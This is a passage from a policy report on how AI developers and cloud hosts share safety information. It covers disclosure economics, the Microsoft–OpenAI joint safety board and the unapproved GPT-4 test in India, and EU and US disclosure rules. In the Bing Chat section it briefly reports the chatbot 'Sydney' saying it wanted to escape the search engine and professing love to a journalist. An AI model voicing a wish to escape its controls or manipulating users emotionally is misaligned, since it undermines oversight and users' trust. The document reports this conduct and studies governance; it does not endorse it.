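Unravelling also depends on the host being able to take in everything it receives. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's results and finds that the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and shows the host three. The best three would average about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for three chosen at random. A buyer who knows the number of tests can allow for this. In Milgrom's model, the buyer does so by assuming that no unreported result is better than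 the worst reported one. Three accurate results could easily mislead a host that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran.

A further assumption, that both companies agree on which results are good, is doubtful for many AI tests. A high score for finding software flaws may attract a security firm and alarm a government, and a high refusal rate may reassure a school but annoy a programmer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a company can be better off saying nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants. The host also finds silence harder to interpret in such cases, because the hidden score might be too high or too low.

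Silence hurts the developer only if the host responds by offering worse terms. I expect this assumption to fail most often, and these objections do not address it.

AWS sold R1 despite DeepSeek's public silence, though AWS may have seen private results or run its own tests. A developer loses nothing by staying silent if its model is popular enough for a host to sell it on the usual terms anyway. To check how common this is, researchers would need the contracts and accompanying test results for many models, which companies normally keep confidential.

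### When disclosure is expensive

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) explains why a company might withhold a result even when everyone knows it has one. In the model, disclosure has a cost, for example because competitors can use the information.

On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose the host knows that every developer has a result, and disclosing it lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1. If everyone with a result below a cut-off t stays silent, their average result is t/2. A developer at the cut-off gets t − 0.1 from disclosing and t/2 from silence, which are equal when t is 0.2. In general the cut-off is twice the reduction in payoff, so half of all developers stay silent at a reduction of 0.25, and nobody discloses at 0.5 or more.

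The two reasons for silence reinforce each other. If p is 0.75 and disclosure costs 0.1, developers hide everything below about 0.44, compared with 0.33 when disclosure is free.

How much a developer loses by sharing a result depends on who receives it. Anthropic has more to lose by giving unpublished results to a competitor such as Google than to a government institute that sells nothing. Anthropic could reasonably tell the institute more, even though Google has more practical use for the information.

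Tomei and colleagues see audits as a possible compromise, because an auditor can examine a system without exposing the developer's technology to everyone else. If an auditor's summary lowered the cost of disclosure from 0.25 to 0.05, the cut-off in this example would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The host would still have to trust the auditor, but it would hear about many more of the bad results.

A developer that withholds details of its safety results that an attacker could use may be protecting the public, its own sales or both, and the host can't tell which from the silence alone.

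### Whether to run the test at all

In these examples, the developer either has a test result or doesn't. In practice, the developer decides whether to run the test, and a duty to disclose can affect that decision.

Suppose testing is free and nobody can see whether a developer has done it. If disclosure is voluntary, testing can only help a developer, who can show a good result and hide a bad one. The host knows this and assumes that a developer that discloses nothing has tested its model and got a bad result. All developers therefore test, and all but those with the worst results disclose them.

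Now suppose a law requires developers to disclose every test result, and the authorities can catch anyone who hides one. The host can then believe a developer that says it has no result, so it gives the untested model the average estimate of 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing by testing, and even a small cost is a reason not to. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude that, for this reason, mandatory disclosure can leave buyers with less information than voluntary disclosure.

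*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favourable to mandatory disclosure by sellers. In its model, sellers have to pay for information, some more than others. When disclosure is voluntary, they have too much incentive to test, because a seller that gets a bad result can keep quiet and pass the product off as untested. Money spent on information that affects only the price is wasted. But if the information helps someone use or improve the product, mandatory disclosure gives sellers about the right incentive to test, because buyers pay more for the improvement.

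For example, suppose a test lets a developer repair any model with safety below 0.4, raising it to 0.4. This improves 40% of models by an average of 0.2, so the test is worth an average of 0.08 per model. Under mandatory disclosure, the developer gets better terms worth the same amount and runs the test if it costs less than 0.08.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Mandatory disclosure discourages tests that only sort good products from bad ones, but it can preserve the incentive to run tests that lead to repairs. Many safety tests lead to repairs, since a developer can retrain a classifier after learning how it fails.

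Shavell's result depends on the buyer paying for the whole improvement, but many victims of AI misuse are neither customers nor hosts. If the host's terms reflect only half of the benefit, the test in the example is worth 0.04 to the developer. The developer would then skip the test if it cost 0.05, even though it is worth 0.08 to everyone together. This is a good reason to combine any duty to disclose with a duty to test.

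These results are theoretical and would be hard to confirm for AI developers, because researchers would need to know which tests companies considered but decided not to run, as well as the ones they ran.

### When a host prefers not to ask

A host may not want all the information a developer could give it. It earns money from listing a model, and learning about a problem may oblige it to give up that income. It may also face greater liability if it knew about the problem and sold the model anyway.

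Suppose a host expects to earn 100 from a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the model has the flaw and the host doesn't know, the host expects to lose 60 through lawsuits and lost customers. If the host knows and does nothing, it expects to lose 300.

| What the host does | Earnings if there is no flaw | Earnings if there is a flaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 100 | 40 | 94 |
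| Asks, and drops a flawed model | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Asks, and pays 20 to deal with a flaw | 100 | 80 | 98 |

In general, the host asks when responding to bad news would cost it less than the 60 it expects to lose through ignorance. It therefore asks if it can solve the problem for 20, perhaps with a filter, but not if the only safe response is to drop the model. The host doesn't count harm to people who can't sue it or take their business elsewhere.

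A law that punishes a host only for flaws it knew about makes this worse, because it raises the loss of 300 and leaves the loss of 60 unchanged. If the host were also responsible for flaws that a reasonable test would have found, its expected loss from ignorance might rise from 60 to 150. Not asking would then earn it an average of 85, so it would ask even if it might have to drop the model.

Another problem with a host running its own tests is that its competitors share the benefit. Suppose a test costs 5 and leads to a repair worth 3 to each of three cloud companies. The test is worth 9 to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, or the developer could pay a host for useful findings.

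### When a host gains from a rival's bad news

A host that sells its own models may have the opposite motive and look hard for flaws in a competitor's. Suppose it earns $20 from each customer who uses an outside model and $50 from each who uses its own. If the outside model disappears, 60% of its customers switch to the host's model and the rest leave, the host earns an average of $30 per original customer instead of $20. It earns more whenever over 40% switch.

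A host that competes with the developer can still report accurate findings, and may well be the most determined tester. But the developer has good reason to ask for the prompts and success rates instead of accepting a summary. It may also give such a host less information to begin with, which is another disadvantage of disclosure. Amazon's motives are harder to predict because it both competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it.

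A host that finds a flaw usually does best by telling the developer first. The developer can fix the flaw at its own expense, and the host keeps both the model and a good working relationship. Telling an authority becomes more attractive in some circumstances:

- The developer disputes the finding or is slow to act, and the host wants a record that it raised the alarm.
- The flaw is serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, but the host would lose customers to other clouds if it acted alone.
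- The host expects to gain if the authority restricts a competitor's model.

A host may lose much less revenue when the authority restricts a model everywhere than when the host withdraws it alone. Suppose the model brings in 100. If only that host drops it, customers can find the same model on another cloud, and the host may lose nearly all of that revenue. If the authority restricts it everywhere, customers have to choose a different model, and a host with a large catalogue might keep 60 of the 100.

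A host could call officials out of honest concern or self-interest. Amazon's call to the government in June could have been motivated by a real fear about security, commercial interest or both, and the public accounts don't establish which. Its internal messages and full correspondence with Anthropic would be better evidence of its motive than the call itself.

### Why a weak rule for one company can reduce safety

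Even if both companies knew everything, they would still have to decide how much work each should do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this decision for a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. A host that adds filters and monitoring resembles the specialist in some ways, though it may change the model itself less.

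The model has two measures of quality, performance and safety, and the game proceeds in order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of performance and safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist improves it further, or walks away.
5. They share the revenue, which rises with the final performance and safety. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

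Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so a large improvement costs more if one company makes all of it than if each makes part. In the simplest version, performance doesn't matter, revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and an improvement of 0.25 costs 0.0625. The table uses Laufer and colleagues' formulas.

| Rule | Safety from the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
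|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At least 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| At least 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.4 makes the final product less safe than it would be with no rule, when the companies reach 0.5. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must now reach 0.4 by itself. The developer then gets half of the revenue, 0.20, at no cost, which is slightly more than it earned before. The specialist complies instead of walking away because it still makes a small profit.

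With an equal split, this happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist would raise safety to 0.6, but the specialist would do nearly all the work and make no profit. In the example Laufer and colleagues use for their proof, the companies also renegotiate the split, and a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The drop is tiny, but they prove that every game of this simple type in which the companies share revenue has some weak rule for the specialist that reduces safety.

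Rules for both companies can work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They couldn't reach this outcome with an informal promise, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. The rule makes each company's promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Adding performance to Laufer and colleagues' model makes the division of work even less balanced. When they simulated rules that applied only to the specialist, under different assumptions about how the costs of performance and safety interact, the developer improved only performance and left safety to the specialist. In another example, with three specialists, a minimum requirement for the specialists reduced safety in two of the three uses and in total.

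A law that required only hosts to have safeguards might have a similar effect, since developers could spend less on safeguards of their own. The effect would probably be weaker for a company like Anthropic, which also sells its models directly and needs safeguards for its own service. It could be stronger for a developer that reaches nearly all its customers through hosts.

The model covers effort but not disclosure. In it, the specialist can see exactly how safe the developer has made the AI system before deciding what to add, whereas a host may have to guess. Suppose the developer has reached a safety level of only 0.1, but the host believes it is 0.25 and adds the usual 0.25. The final level is 0.35, but the host thinks it is 0.5. A host therefore needs reliable test results before it can sensibly decide how much to add.

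Laufer and colleagues support their proofs with simulations of nearly 50,000 games, not with data from companies. To measure the effect in practice, researchers would have to compare what developers spend on safeguards before and after a rule for hosts takes effect, and exclude what developers would have spent anyway to protect their own services.

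## The joint review board of Microsoft and OpenAI

A host that has to guess how safe a model is may add too little protection of its own. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to avoid this guesswork by reviewing models together. In 2021 they set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on members of the public in India before the board had approved it. One of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee.

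The Deployment Safety Board (the "safety board") reviewed models for both Microsoft and OpenAI. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw OpenAI as a whole and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it briefly did in November 2023.

### How the review was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, a few weeks before Altman's dismissal. The process ran roughly as follows:

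1. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds.
2. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a further product or service.
3. Staff wrote up how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including any attacks on the model and outside evaluations.
4. The safety board reviewed the model, which included finding out what it could do.
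5. Microsoft then reviewed the model separately inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect.

This design would give a host much of what it needs. The host helps set the thresholds, sees the evidence behind the developer's conclusions, and tests the safeguards in the form its customers will use. Because a model's capabilities trigger the review, even a small trial with real users should require one.

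Microsoft's description of the safety board leaves out its members, its thresholds and how it made decisions. It also omits whether one company could overrule the other, and whom a company had to tell if it went ahead without approval.

Microsoft says the companies put several frontier models, including GPT-4, through the process. It gives no date, findings or decision for the GPT-4 review, so readers can't tell whether the review came before or after GPT-4 reached Bing's users.

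More is public about OpenAI's own testing. The Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023) describes 50 academics and experts who spent six months testing GPT-4 for weaknesses. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. The safety board would have needed to know about a result like that, but the article does not show what the board saw.

Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, was not very impressed by the safety board's early work. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*.

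### The test in India

Microsoft says OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022. Microsoft ran Bing, so it could presumably try the model on users without further help from OpenAI.

*The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, without the safety board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice.

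In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been true, but Microsoft didn't say whether it had later tested GPT-4 there. According to a letter to Altman from the US legislators Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, Microsoft denied the GPT-4 test when a former OpenAI employee reported it, then reversed its position. Madhyamam dates Microsoft's confirmation to after the *New Yorker* article, but this must be a mistake, because the letter was already public by May 2025.

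Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because the companies would need a process that people reliably followed when models became more dangerous.

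Microsoft's reversal and Campbell's testimony make it very likely that the unapproved test took place. The claim that OpenAI advised against it is less well supported, because it rests on the magazine's reporting and makes OpenAI look better.

What went wrong for users is less clear. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described evidence that a test version of Bing's chatbot was already misbehaving in India in late 2022. Fortune (2023) likewise reported that Indian users had used the troubled chatbot months before its official launch. The dates fit the GPT-4 test, but Microsoft was also testing older models in India, so these users may have been talking to one of those.

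### What OpenAI's directors knew

The accounts suggest that several people at both companies knew about the test before the directors did.

| Who | What they knew about the test | When |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff running the test | That GPT-4 was in Bing | During the test |
| OpenAI staff | That Microsoft planned it, if they did advise against it | Before the test |
| Altman | That it had happened, according to his critics | By the time of a directors' meeting |
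| Tasha McCauley, a director | That it had happened without approval | After that meeting, from an employee |
| Bing users in India | Nothing, according to *The New Yorker* | During the test |

The story of the meeting comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* retells it and says that Altman attended the meeting but didn't mention the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, also says that he failed to tell the directors. These two accounts probably share a source, so neither should count as confirming the other. The criticism holds only if Altman knew about the test by then. He probably did if OpenAI had argued with Microsoft about it beforehand, but someone more junior could have handled the argument.

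The directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Gizmodo, summarising *The New Yorker*, adds that the misstatement emerged when a director asked for documentation of the approvals.

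The directors also had little first-hand knowledge of the model. Nathan Labenz, one of GPT-4's outside testers, writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he later encountered the directors and found that they were unaware of GPT-4's jailbreaks and had not tried the model before its early release. In May 2024 Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and that all four who dismissed Altman had stopped believing what he told them (Fortune, 2024).

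Altman disputes this account. At the trial he refused to concede that the directors had dismissed him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI won the case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) notes. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who knew about the India test. A judge in separate copyright suits has ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions from the case, including those of Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, so more evidence may emerge.

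### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

A year after the India test, people at OpenAI disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go through the safety board. This time the developer allegedly tried to avoid the review.

Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, in which Altman indicated that the company's lawyers thought no review was necessary. According to Gizmodo, when Murati asked the general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". In her deposition for the trial, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth.

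The evidence is therefore fairly strong that Altman made the claim and that it was wrong. It is less certain that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyer said it was and asked David Schizer, an expert on charities, to assume so. Schizer replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and his answer concerned the duties of directors, so it is not evidence about the release.

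The dispute also shows a weakness of capability thresholds. The person who decides whether an updated model has crossed one may also want to release it quickly. The companies could have avoided the argument by requiring every new version to go to the safety board, which could approve minor updates in a day.

### The warning before Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot based on GPT-4, in February 2023. That June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

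The warning was right. Within days of the launch, the chatbot told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him.

Microsoft may have fully understood OpenAI's warning and decided that a limited launch of Bing Chat was the best way to find the remaining problems. Microsoft says that it tested the model with OpenAI, carried out many further rounds of testing on the product and released it to a limited group first. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes an interview that month in which Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued that nobody can perfect a product in a laboratory and that companies have to test it with people. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's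 unhinged responses* concludes that Microsoft seems to have ignored OpenAI, which may be too harsh.

In that case, telling Microsoft more would not have delayed the launch. OpenAI might have had more influence if the companies had agreed not to launch until the model met a condition based on its warning, such as a maximum number of bizarre replies in 1,000 long conversations. Testing long conversations would have made sense, since Microsoft later listed a cap on exchanges per session among its safeguards for Bing Chat.

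Mehdi's argument is also a poor defence of the India test. Testing with the public can reveal problems that laboratory work misses, but Microsoft could have asked the safety board to approve a small trial. *The New Yorker* also reports that the users in India didn't know they were taking part in a test.

### Other hosts and other developers

Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve. Since then, OpenAI has restructured Microsoft's financial stake, in 2025, and AWS has begun selling OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Microsoft's description predates these changes, so it doesn't show whether the safety board still exists.

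If the board did survive, offering OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock creates a problem that the companies didn't face in 2021. This looks like a downstream deployment, so a board that includes Microsoft could delay a product sold by one of Microsoft's main competitors. If the joint review covered only Microsoft's services, customers of the two clouds might receive the same model after very different checks.

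Companies also cooperate on safety without a joint board. In the same 2023 paper, Microsoft says that when it hosted Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, it turned on its own content filter by default. That protects customers whether or not the developer takes part in a review. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft says was working on guidance for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. More recently, Anthropic began a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The forum and the scale can help companies describe a problem in the same terms, but neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

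### Vetoes, notice and consequences

Reports of the India test refer to the safety board's "approval" or "clearance", which implies that it could refuse. Whether a release needed both companies' consent matters a great deal. If each company's reviewers independently miss 20% of serious flaws, 4% of the flaws get through when both companies must approve a model, and 36% when either can approve it alone. But requiring both approvals also blocks more safe models. If each company wrongly objects to 10% of them, again independently, together they block 19%.

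The safety board's reviewers would not have been fully independent, since both companies relied on the same documents and would probably have missed some of the same flaws. With a double veto, the share that gets through would therefore be between 4% and 20%. Microsoft's separate review of the finished product could catch some of what the board missed, which is a good reason to keep it.

Whatever the formal rule was, Microsoft had the model and the search engine, so OpenAI could stop the India test only if Microsoft respected its objection. Any developer that gives its weights to a host is in much the same position.

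The rules on notice seem to have failed inside OpenAI. If OpenAI did advise against the test, it had already heard about it from Microsoft, but the news didn't reach OpenAI's directors. The safety board could have sent its decisions, and reports of any unapproved test, straight to the directors of both companies. Toner could correct the claim about three approvals because somebody could check what the safety board had decided, so even a body with a weak veto is useful if it keeps good records that directors can read.

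The partnership grew after the India test. Microsoft launched Bing Chat within months and invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. The test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman almost a year later, according to TechCrunch, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Altman soon returned, and McCauley resigned.

A contract could set a consequence for the breach itself, such as delaying the host's access to the next model by six months. OpenAI would have found such a term hard to enforce in 2022 because it depended on Microsoft for computing power.

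## What the law requires them to tell each other

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote their own rules for jointly reviewing models, and OpenAI could do little when Microsoft went ahead without approval. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since required developers to disclose much more about their models. Most of this information goes to the public, government bodies or companies that build products on a model. The main EU and US rules do not clearly entitle a company that only hosts a model to see the developer's safety tests, and they do not require it to share its own.

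### How EU law classes a host

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for models on the "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

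A developer can place a model on the market through another company's service. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples include a programming interface, a public repository and a cloud computing service. So Fable 5 would have been on the EU market once AWS began to offer it from its Stockholm region, even if Anthropic itself had sold nothing in Europe.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer, not the host, remains the provider. The same should apply to managed hosting, since the developer still made the model and sells it under its own name.

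A host can become the provider of a model in two main ways. It can pay another company to develop a model and then market that model as its own. It can also modify an existing model so heavily that the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the host would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a filter doesn't train the model, so it doesn't count toward this threshold.

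The Act defines a "distributor" as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market (SpringLex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). An AI system is a model together with the other parts that make it usable, such as a chat window. A host that sells access to a bare model, as AWS does with Claude, is therefore probably not a distributor under the Act, even though it distributes the model in the everyday sense. It could be a distributor of a finished chatbot that it resells.

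The difference affects what a host must report. Under Article 24, a distributor that learns a high-risk system presents a risk must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities. A host that finds a jailbreak in a bare model, as Amazon did, has no equivalent duty.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, although those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

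### What developers must tell companies that build on their models

Article 53(1)(b) contains the Act's main rule on sharing information about models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model's provider must proactively give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The Commission calls these companies downstream providers.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a developer must provide. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The developer must also explain how to integrate the model and describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from.

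The list does not include safety test results. From the information about testing data, a customer can learn what the developer tested the model on, but not how the model performed. Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer must record its evaluation results, but it only has to give them to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask.

A customer could argue that it is entitled to more, because the documentation must also give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A customer can't easily understand Fable 5's limitations without knowing how often its safeguards fail. But a developer could reply that a general description is enough, or rely on the Act's protection for trade secrets.

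The same protection for trade secrets may weaken even the explicit requirements. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's architecture or number of parameters, both of which are on the Annex XII list. It may give them to European customers in confidence or consider them trade secrets.

A host is entitled to these documents only if it builds its own AI system. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which built Copilot on OpenAI's GPT model. Microsoft is a downstream provider when it sells Copilot, but when it sells access to a GPT model in Foundry, its customers are the downstream providers. Microsoft will probably still see the documents in that case because its customers need them, but the documents won't include the test results that matter most to a host.

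Open-weight repositories may receive even less information. Developers don't have to produce either set of documents if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users don't qualify. The exemption also doesn't cover models that present systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

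A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model. The overview lists paid hosted access as a sign that a developer is making money from a model. This could matter to a developer that publishes its weights but also takes a share of a cloud company's fees.

The Commission's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The Code is for model providers, so a host with no models of its own has no reason to sign.

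### High-risk uses and the supply chain

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. These rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, after legislators postponed them in 2026. Article 25 divides the work among the companies involved.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

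This information is close to what a host needs to know about a model. But a host would receive it only by becoming the provider of a high-risk system and taking on all the duties of that role. The original provider can also avoid the duty to share it by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) is more relevant to ordinary hosting. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for that system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

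Schnurr treats a cloud host as an "intermediary input supplier", so the host has to disclose information to its customer. The customer often has a contract with the host but none with the model's developer. The host may therefore owe its customer information about the model that it doesn't have and the developer does, and Article 25(4) contains almost nothing about how the host should get it.

### A Canadian model on a German cloud

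Suppose a developer in Toronto trains a text model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and keeps its weights private. It offers the model in the EU only through a cloud company in Frankfurt. A recruitment company in Madrid uses the service to build a tool that ranks job applicants.

The Toronto developer is the model's provider because it has placed the model on the EU market through the Frankfurt cloud. It must appoint a representative in the EU before the launch. The Madrid company is the provider of the recruitment tool. The Frankfurt company is not the provider of either the model or the tool.

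| Who discloses | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto developer | AI Office, on request | Technical documentation, including evaluation results |
| Toronto developer | Madrid company | Annex XII documentation |
| Toronto developer | The public | Summary of the training content |
| Frankfurt host | Madrid company | Whatever their written agreement specifies, once the high-risk rules apply |

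The Act does not require the Toronto developer to send the Frankfurt host its test results, or the host to send the developer reports of misuse. If they share this information, they do it under their own contract.

But if the developer's terms explicitly exclude the EU and the Madrid company builds the model into its product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of the model as well as the tool. It would then have to document a model it knows little about. The host's position is less clear, because the rule concerns a company that builds the model into a system.

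If the developer had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Act would presume that the model presents systemic risk. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It would also have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

In Frankfurt, the host owns that infrastructure, so the developer can't meet these duties alone. The developer therefore has a strong reason to put security checks and incident reports into the contract. The Act leaves it to the developer to obtain them, which may be difficult if the host is much larger.

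### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results.

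SB 53 gives hosts no separate right to information. A host can read the published report, but the developer may publish it as late as launch day and leave out trade secrets. The host doesn't have to report an incident on its own service unless it is also the model's developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties under both laws for models they train, but not for models they only sell.

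California's AB 853 covers hosting platforms, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as any website or application from which Californians can download a generative AI system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must not knowingly offer a system that does not add California's required labels to AI-generated content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

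Hugging Face fits this definition, but Bedrock's managed service does not, because its customers don't download the model. The rule doesn't address dangerous capabilities. It builds on California's AI Transparency Act, whose duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

Under AB 853, a repository will need to know whether each system adds the labels, so it has reason to ask developers. But the law uses the word "knowingly", so ignorance may be a defence, which gives the repository an incentive not to ask.

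The older act comes closer to regulating what a developer tells a managed host. Developers of systems with more than one million monthly users must put transparency terms into their contracts with licensees, according to LexBlog. A cloud company that licenses an image generator may therefore have to promise to keep the generator's labels working. Legislators could likewise have required developers to give licensees their safety test results whenever they license a model.

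### The 30-day federal assessment

The federal government's arrangement is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a framework for assessing the most powerful models before release. The National Security Agency would decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

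Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they work with officials to choose those partners. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, although the government restricted Fable 5 through export controls ten days later.

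The order does not mention hosts. It provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so they might receive some assessments as developers. But officials seem unlikely to give them an assessment of a competitor's model.

A host such as AWS might also count as a trusted partner. If a developer gave the government access on 1 September and its trusted partners access on 1 October, AWS could begin its own tests in October as a partner, but the order would not entitle it to the government's results. If AWS weren't a partner, it might have to prepare a launch without knowing that the government was still assessing the model. The developer could tell AWS about the assessment, unless secrecy rules prevented it.

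The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, so it may contain a rule on hosts that outsiders don't know about. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose whether they took part. A host that hears nothing can't tell whether a model did well, did badly or was never assessed.

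Developers have separate agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5's safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google and Microsoft joined as developers, and their agreements don't appear to give their cloud divisions the results for other companies' models.

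The table compares these rules for a company that hosts models but does not develop them.

| Rule | Who discloses | Who receives it | Role of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
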